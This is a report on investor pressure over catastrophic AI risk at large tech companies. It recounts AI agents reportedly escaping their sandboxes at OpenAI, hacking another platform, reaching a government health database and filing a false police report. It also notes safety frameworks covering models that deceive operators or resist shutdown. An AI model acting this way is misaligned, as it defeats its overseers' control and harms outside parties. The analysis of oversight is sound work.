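The supporting statement for Alphabet's 2026 misinformation proposal includes the phrase "existential threat". According to Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation*, the filers meant a threat to generative AI itself, which might not survive if people stopped trusting it. They also warned of "epistemic collapse", in which users increasingly can't tell what is true. That would be a serious loss and might make a later disaster harder to manage, but it isn't mass death or loss of control. The supporting text published by ICCR also quotes a PC Magazine reviewer who thought Google's video generator could "create disinformation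 on a catastrophic scale", where "catastrophic" describes the amount of disinformation.

The SOC Investment Group, the coalition of union investors that campaigned against Amazon's directors, comes closest to being an exception. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence* notes that even the leading laboratories acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society". But SOC attributes this view to the laboratories, and none of the initiatives listed below that statement addresses these risks. They concern the return on AI spending, the stock market listings of AI companies, and weak boards.

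Lydia Kuykendall of Mercy Investment Services, which has filed AI proposals at Alphabet and Amazon, told Sustainable Investor that investors need to "put guardrails around what is happening today" so that people are protected against long-term existential risks. But the requests in Mercy's proposals don't mention catastrophic risk, so a company that agreed to them wouldn't have to give shareholders anything specific on the subject.

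Press summaries can also make a request look broader than it was. FF News reported that the AFL-CIO wanted Amazon to have a committee to address "AI-associated risks", which would cover almost any risk from AI. The AFL-CIO had asked for a committee on AI's risks to human rights.

### Looking for an exception

The main published counts include no proposal on superintelligence, artificial general intelligence, extinction, biological weapons or frontier safety frameworks. Such a proposal would probably have attracted attention.

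Mishra lists 13 subjects of AI-related proposals that reached ballots at US companies between 2022 and mid-2025, from board oversight to water. The subject closest to catastrophic risk is "weapons development", which probably refers to a proposal at Microsoft's December 2024 meeting about the company's work for armies, not to the risk that a user might design a weapon with its models. Glass Lewis extends the record to 2026 for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and finds that the social proposals covered subjects such as advertising, discrimination and deepfakes. Makinde and Lee count about 55 AI proposals filed in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025, and sort the main issues into human rights, misinformation, disclosure and the environment.

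Microsoft's shareholders voted on six proposals in December 2025. Boardroom Alpha's *Microsoft Corp* lists their subjects as censorship and a European security programme, oversight of AI data, data centres in countries with human rights concerns, human rights due diligence, AI for oil and gas, and the ethics of training data.

Excluded proposals are harder to trace. Minerva Analytics' *Amazon Shareholder Proposals* reports that the seven proposals Amazon planned to exclude in 2026 included ones on AI, diversity, human rights, lobbying and plastics. The AI proposal was apparently the one on responsible AI. Because the report names only five subjects for seven proposals, it is good but incomplete evidence that Amazon didn't exclude one on catastrophic risk.

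Outside the four companies, Berkshire Hathaway shareholders voted in 2025 on a broader proposal, which asked for a committee of independent directors to address the risks of developing and deploying AI across Berkshire's operations, portfolio companies and new investments. It won 3.56% of the vote, according to PRI's *Charter committee to address risks of AI development and deployment*. The wording easily covers catastrophic risk but doesn't mention it, and Berkshire doesn't build frontier models.

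These counts are better evidence about requests than about supporting statements. They group proposals by subject, so they would miss a sentence about extinction inside a proposal on board oversight. They also miss proposals that filers withdrew before the ballot and never publicised. None of the counts includes Microsoft's December 2026 ballot, which is too recent.

Investors could most easily have raised catastrophic risk without a public record in private talks with the companies. Norway's fund held talks on responsible AI with 15 companies in 2024 and hasn't published what it asked each one. A fund manager may have questioned Google's executives about biological weapons without disclosing it. Counts of proposals also leave out questions asked at annual meetings. It is safe to conclude only that investors haven't put catastrophic risk to a vote by name at these companies, since some may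 have raised it in other ways.

### After the security incidents of 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own. The complaint alleges that OpenAI took days to notice, and that AI companies then began investigating many similar "loss of control" events. These allegedly included an agent gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and an AI system sending a false report to the police in Philadelphia.

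These incidents are relevant because they were actual losses of control, though small and not catastrophic, at companies in which Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet have large stakes.

Other groups responded before shareholders did. On 28 July, Washenko (2026) reported in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* that a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed a letter asking for regulation. In November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX in California, seeking a court order under the state's unfair business practices law. The groups are suing as campaigners, not investors, and they didn't sue Microsoft or Amazon.

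Shareholders have been silent partly because of timing. Amazon and Meta held their 2026 meetings in May and Alphabet held its on 5 June, all before the July incident. The deadline for proposals at Microsoft's 8 December meeting had also passed. That meeting is therefore the first at any of the four companies where a shareholder could ask the board about these events, and the first proposals written in response to them would be for 2027.

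The earliest known proposals for 2027 are about money. On 30 November the SOC Investment Group announced proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. In the Amazon text, SOC Investment Group (2026) asks for a report on the return on investment in data centres, the company's own models and AI laboratories. It also asks how much revenue Amazon would need to match its returns of the past ten years. SOC cites capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026 and free cash flow, the money left after that spending, of minus $42 billion over the latest 12 months.

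SOC's evidence includes Amazon's July 2026 announcement that it was winding down most of its own AI models and moving towards frontier models. SOC objects that competitors have a long head start. An investor worried about catastrophic risk would object that a company trying to catch up has a reason to hurry its safety tests, and that argument could have supported a very different request. SOC doesn't make it, and Amazon could answer the proposal with figures alone.

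SOC also wrote to three of Anthropic's underwriters in October, urging them to postpone the company's stock market listing, and to prospective investors in November. It describes these letters as critiques of the companies' operations and governance. None were addressed to Alphabet or Amazon, Anthropic's largest corporate shareholders. More proposals may follow, since the deadline to submit them for Alphabet's 2027 meeting is about 25 December.

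### What the companies' safety frameworks name

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all name mass-casualty weapons in their frontier safety frameworks. The table describes the versions that they published in 2025.

| Company | Weapons that could kill many people | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Named: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Named: models that deceive their operators or resist correction and shutdown |
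| Microsoft | Named: the same four kinds of weapon | General words: advanced autonomy, including AI that does AI research |
| Amazon | Named: the same four kinds of weapon | General words: AI that fully automates AI research |
| Meta | Named: chemical and biological weapons | Absent |

Each company sets a level of model ability at which it promises to act, and these thresholds are much more specific than any shareholder request in the tables above. Amazon's threshold for weapons, for example, is a model that could enable someone without expertise to produce and use a weapon reliably. Google's February 2025 version describes a model that would substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause a mass-casualty event. Meta says it will stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome if it can't reduce the danger enough.

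The companies are less explicit about loss of control. Google added a section in February 2025 on models that might deceive people and undermine human control, and extended it that September to models that interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down. Microsoft and Amazon watch for models that can do AI research on their own, an ability that could lead to loss of control. Amazon says its concern is that such a model would speed up work on weapons and cyberattacks, which is misuse by people rather than loss of control. Meta's 2025 framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

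California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, which is a lower threshold than this report uses.

In September 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that any pursuit of superintelligence must help humanity and that the technology must remain under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). Shareholders could cite this statement when they ask Microsoft's board how it will meet those conditions.

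### What the companies tell investors

The companies are much vaguer in the documents they write for investors. US companies must describe in their annual reports the main risks of investing in their shares. Shareholders who filed a proposal at Alphabet quoted the company's warning on AI, which covers "harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination", intellectual property, defamation, data privacy, cybersecurity "and other issues", the only part that could include a biological weapon.

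Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2025 contains a broader warning, also in general terms, that poor AI practices by Microsoft or others could lead to incidents that harm individuals, customers or society. Meta's report for 2024 is closer to Alphabet's, with a list that includes misinformation, deepfakes, bias, privacy and cybersecurity. In its proxy statement, Amazon (2026) told shareholders that a board committee oversees its policies on corporate social responsibility and "related risks". It gave this oversight as an example of how it protects the company and didn't mention dangerous models.

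An investor who read only Alphabet's warning would therefore find roughly the same subjects that shareholder proposals have raised: false content, discrimination, data and privacy. The investor would have to read a technical document from Google DeepMind to learn that Google tests whether its models could help with mass-casualty weapons and plans for the possibility that models resist shutdown.

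## Arguments for and against investors pressing on catastrophic risk

An investor that wants to question Alphabet or Amazon about catastrophic risk needs a reason that fits its legal duty to earn returns for its clients. One such reason is that an investor with a stake in nearly every listed company can lose more from damage to the whole economy than it gains from the company that caused the damage. This is called the universal-owner argument.

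### The universal-owner argument in numbers

Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, traces the idea of the universal owner to a 1996 book by Robert Monks and Nell Minow. James Hawley and Andrew Williams later wrote that a universal owner "owns" the economy, so it bears the cost when the economy does badly. Madison Condon, a law professor, gives the example of an investor with shares in both oil and food companies. If climate change hurts the food companies, the investor may gain overall by getting the oil companies to cut their emissions, even if that lowers their profits.

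Most of this literature is about climate change, but in 2021 Hawley and Jon Lukomnik listed AI among the risks to the whole market. Alex Friedman, co-founder of the data company Novata, argues in the Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda* that large asset owners should treat existential risk as a binding part of how they invest. They would fund companies in high-risk fields only if those companies passed independent safety audits.

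The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose listed shares worldwide are worth $130 trillion, and one AI company accounts for $4 trillion of that. Releasing a model six months early would add $40 billion to the company's value, but it would also add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that halves the value of every share.

| | People who own only this company | People who own every listed company |
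|---|---|---|
| Value of their shares | $4 trillion | $130 trillion |
| Gain from early release | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Expected loss (0.1% of half the value) | $2 billion | $65 billion |
| Net result | Gain of $38 billion | Loss of $25 billion |

The first group should want the early release, and the second should want the company to wait. Norway's fund holds close to 1.5% of the world's listed shares, according to OneStop ESG's *What the World’s Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Expects From Companies*. If it also held 1.5% of this company, it would lose about $375 million in expectation from the early release. It would lose more if the company's $40 billion came from taking customers from rivals in which the fund also holds shares.

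### Where the numbers weaken

The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. In this example, the early release is worthwhile for universal owners only if it raises the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. If it raises the risk by 0.01 points, the expected loss is only $6.5 billion and they should welcome the release.

Experts disagree by far more than that. One Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Yann LeCun has dismissed such fears altogether. These views concern the total risk, but an investor needs to know how much one company's decision changes it,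 and there are far fewer estimates of that.

The benefits of AI can also overturn the result, because a fund that owns the whole market shares in them as well as in the damage. If the early release made the model's customers productive enough to raise all share prices by 0.05%, universal owners would gain $65 billion, which would cancel the expected loss.

Waiting reduces risk less if rivals carry on. If a competitor soon released something just as dangerous, so that waiting removed only a quarter of the added risk, waiting would save universal owners about $16 billion and cost the company $40 billion. Experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) say that no single company can credibly slow down on its own.

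Universal owners have a partial answer, since they can ask Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta for the same thing at the same time. But they have no votes at state-owned or privately held laboratories, and competition law could stop them from getting rivals to slow down together. Friedman says his plan carries no antitrust risk because a neutral non-profit would collect and publish the data. This is a good defence of sharing data, but a weaker defence of large investors jointly withholding money from companies that miss a standard.

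The calculation is least suited to extinction. If everyone died, shareholders would lose $130 trillion, compared with $65 trillion in a severe crash, so extinction counts as only twice as bad. The calculation also gives too little weight to harm to people who contribute little to listed companies' profits. Roberto Tallarita, whose work Gosling summarises, found that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have over half the world's people but provide 8% of the portfolio revenues of BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people there could do only modest damage to such a portfolio.

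A better reason for investors to care about extinction is that pension savers don't want to die. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that companies and funds should serve shareholders' wider wishes as well as their financial interests. This theory differs from universal ownership, and a fund relying on it would usually need its members' permission to accept lower returns.

Gosling proposes two tests for any use of the universal-owner argument. There must be credible evidence that reducing the risk would improve returns across the portfolio, and investors must have tools that can reduce it without excessive cost. He finds that the popular goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C has difficulty meeting either test, and he recommends more modest goals.

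A modest request on AI does well on cost. A $1 million safety report would pay for itself if it cut the chance of the $65 trillion loss by one in 65 million. However, stakes that large can make almost any request look worthwhile, so the second test matters more. Investors would need some evidence that the report would change how a company behaves, and past proposals on AI provide very little.

### Duties to clients and deference to boards

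Asset owners and managers have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Gosling explains that in most countries they can't sacrifice returns for a social goal unless clients have told them to. The universal-owner argument is compatible with this duty because the duty covers all of an investor's holdings, so the investor may accept a loss at one company to avoid a larger one elsewhere in the portfolio.

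Directors, however, owe their duty to their own company, as Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock stress in their criticism of the theory. Amazon's directors couldn't justify a costly delay by saying it would protect their shareholders' investments in banks and airlines. A filer therefore also needs to explain why careless development would hurt Amazon itself.

Financial reasons for investors to press companies on catastrophic risk are easier to find than they used to be. In 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks. A developer whose model caused a serious accident could face a longer suspension, lawsuits and the loss of customers.

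Critics can still object that a remote catastrophe isn't material. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (Makinde and Lee, 2026) distinguishes risks to a single investment from systemic risks across many and from an investment's effects on society. Catastrophic risk clearly belongs in the last two groups. It is harder to exclude from the first now that Anthropic has warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock market listing. Lawyers include remote dangers in these documents to protect companies from lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But Amazon and Alphabet each own more than a tenth of Anthropic, so it would be awkward for them to call the subject irrelevant.

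The argument for deferring to boards is that directors know more than investors. Directors can see confidential test results and question the engineers, while a fund's voting team may cover thousands of companies. If shareholders told Google to run a particular test for biological weapons, they might well choose the wrong one. Large funds also have an incentive to leave the work to each other. ECGI's *the battle for investor influence* reports Condon's concern that no single investor takes responsibility for overseeing a company.

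This is a strong objection to shareholders designing safety tests, but a much weaker one to shareholders asking whether a company ran the tests it promised, because that question requires no expertise in biology.

### Whether regulation is the right tool

Unlike investors, a government can bind every developer in its territory, listed or not, and fine those that disobey. Investor pressure also raises a question of legitimacy. Dorothy Lund, another legal scholar whom Gosling discusses, describes the largest asset managers as moving into "private regulation" although their clients are wealthier than the public. OneStop ESG raises a similar concern about Norway's fund, which belongs to one state and helps set standards for companies in many others.

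People inside the laboratories also want governments to help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed the July 2026 letter to the US government. They asked it to help build the technical and political means to slow the whole industry if that becomes necessary, but didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

Friedman replies that rival governments won't cooperate and that only investors have enough reach. This overstates investors' power, because the founders of Alphabet and Meta can outvote them. But investors can be useful without replacing regulators. They can ask whether a company is following the safety plan that California requires it to publish. Gosling also recommends pressing companies to lobby in line with their public positions. For example, an investor could ask Meta which AI safety bills it has opposed and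 why.

### The charge of distraction

Some campaigners think that talk of existential risk helps AI companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which avoided regulation by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives have instead drawn attention to a hypothetical disaster that only they can prevent. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them stopped work.

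He may be right about some executives' motives, though his evidence is mostly about timing. Executives who don't stop development may be insincere, or they may fear that rivals would continue. Either way, the danger can be real even if an executive exploits it. Many people who warn about catastrophic risk, including some of the companies' critics, have no product to protect.

Among investors, present harms have so far drawn attention away from catastrophic risk. None of the shareholder proposals graded in the previous section names catastrophic risk, so the subject hasn't displaced misinformation or surveillance from any ballot. It could start to displace them, because each filer gets only one proposal per meeting and funds have limited time with executives. Microsoft might also prefer discussing a hypothetical risk, such as pathogens, to discussing its military customers.

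Investors can reduce the conflict by asking for safeguards that work against both kinds of harm. An outside auditor with proper access to a Google model could check whether it gives worse medical advice to some groups of people and whether it explains how to make a pathogen more contagious. Rapid incident reports would cover both a chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm and the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. Hugging Face, whose systems the models broke into, detected the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

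Testing for other AI harms overlaps only partly with testing for catastrophic risk. A test for bias won't detect a biological threat, and a company that can choose its own tests will probably choose the cheaper ones. Investors who care about both kinds of risk therefore have to mention both.

### How the instruments favour present-day harm

Human rights due diligence is harder to apply to catastrophic risk because it starts with the people a company might hurt. The shareholders who filed the Microsoft proposal could point to Palestinians under surveillance, but nobody can list the victims of a pandemic that hasn't happened, and most of them could never receive a remedy.

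The UN Guiding Principles ask companies that can't deal with every harm at once to start with the most severe harms and those that would become irreversible if action were delayed. Catastrophic risk fits that description well, so the Principles don't require this bias. But a filer has 500 words to persuade busy fund managers, and a documented case from a newspaper takes less space than an explanation of how a model might resist shutdown.

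The ban on micromanagement adds to the problem by pushing filers to request reports. A report can do a lot about misinformation, since customers and journalists can use a published error rate to press for improvement. But the most important safeguard against a catastrophe may be a firm rule against releasing a dangerous model, and a proposal for such a rule is much harder to get onto a ballot. Voting policies have a similar effect when they threaten directors only after harm has occurred, as Railpen's and San Francisco's do.

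### An illustrative proposal at Microsoft

A filer could work within these limits by holding a company to its own frontier safety framework. Microsoft is a good candidate because it has no controlling shareholder and has agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027. This resolved clause is invented:

> Shareholders request that the Board publish an annual report on Microsoft's compliance with its Frontier Governance Framework, including its commitments on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on advanced autonomy. The report should disclose any departures from the framework, any changes that weakened it, and whether independent experts checked the company's assessments. The Board may omit confidential, legally privileged and security-sensitive information.

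The supporting statement could cite the escape of OpenAI's models, since Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI. It could also cite the suspension of Anthropic's models as an example of the financial cost. The universal-owner argument would need only a sentence or two. Because the request itself mentions mass-casualty weapons, Microsoft couldn't satisfy it with a report on bias and privacy.

| Ground for leaving it out | Likely result |
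|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Should survive, because AI safety is a major public issue and AI is central to Microsoft |
| Micromanagement | Should survive, because the filer sets no tests, thresholds or release dates |
| Substantially implemented | The main danger, because Microsoft already publishes a yearly report on responsible AI |
| Duplication or resubmission | Should survive unless another filer submits a similar request first |
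| Improper under state law | Should survive, because it is a request and the board may refuse |

The filer would need to explain what Microsoft's existing reports leave out. A report can describe the framework and summarise some test results without showing shareholders whether the company ever departed from its own rules. The three disclosures in the second sentence of the request are meant to make that gap obvious. Requesting ten more would make the report more useful but increase the risk that Microsoft would exclude the proposal for micromanagement. If it did, the filer's main recourse would be a lawsuit.

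The proposal has two of the features that tend to attract votes, because it is a request for disclosure and investors can compare the answer with a published commitment. It lacks a documented case of Microsoft breaking its framework, and investors who think the company already discloses enough would vote against it. Norway's fund could vote for or against it. The fund asked for independent verification in 2023, but it opposes proposals when it sees no significant gaps in a company's reporting.

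Judging by recent votes, the request could win a respectable minority. According to Majority Action, eight of the 18 AI proposals in the 2025 season won more than 20% of independent votes, and five won more than 30%. A result between 10% and 25% at Microsoft seems plausible, but this is a guess because shareholders there have never voted on such a request. It would need only 5% to be eligible for resubmission.

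Even a successful vote would have limited effects. Microsoft's board would be reporting on its own conduct, and shareholders might not learn of a January breach until December. Still, an executive who wanted to skip a promised test would know that the board would soon have to tell shareholders or mislead them.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 let the public buy its shares directly but gave these shareholders very little say. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

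| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
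| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the filing. The public's votes could decide a matter in the unusual case where most of the co-founders can't agree, because the co-founders' votes are then divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

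Shareholders who bought at the listing can't file a proposal yet because they haven't met the holding periods in Rule 14a-8. Those with at least $25,000 of stock, or about 300 shares at the offer price, would qualify on 19 November 2027, and the smallest eligible holders would qualify in November 2029. These buyers' first realistic chance to get a proposal on the ballot is therefore in 2028, if the SEC hasn't abolished the rule by then. If 30% of the Class A votes supported a proposal but the founders opposed it, the reported support would be about 15%.

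Unlike the four companies, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which helps an investor worried about catastrophic risk. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and with the interests of people its conduct affects. This gives them more legal room than Amazon's directors have to accept a costly delay that protects everyone else. How they use that room depends largely on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of them.

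Anthropic has also been more explicit with investors than Alphabet, whose warning about AI ends with "and other issues". Anthropic's IPO filing includes more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. The omission is unsurprising because a prospectus is meant to inform buyers of the stock, but universal owners are exposed to both kinds of risk.

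Anthropic's listing prompted public officials to raise catastrophic risk more directly than investors had at the four companies. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office advises the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause its listing plans until it resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Officials from five states asked how the company reconciled its warnings of catastrophic AI risk with going public, as Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reports. Anthropic went ahead with the listing.

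The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement describes Anthropic as "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI that, the statement warns, could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while weakening its safety pledges. According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the organisers cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop unilateral commitments to pause. A report on compliance alone would miss such a change, because a company can weaken a commitment and still comply fully with the new version.

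More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Oliver Hart, the economist who wants companies to serve shareholders' wider wishes; Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI; and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. The signatories therefore share a distrust of Anthropic but don't all agree about how dangerous AI is.

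The statement gives investors limited help in choosing between AI companies. The signatories judge Anthropic mainly against the company's own warnings and promises, which doesn't show that Google or Microsoft is safer. They also don't ask shareholders to take any specific action.
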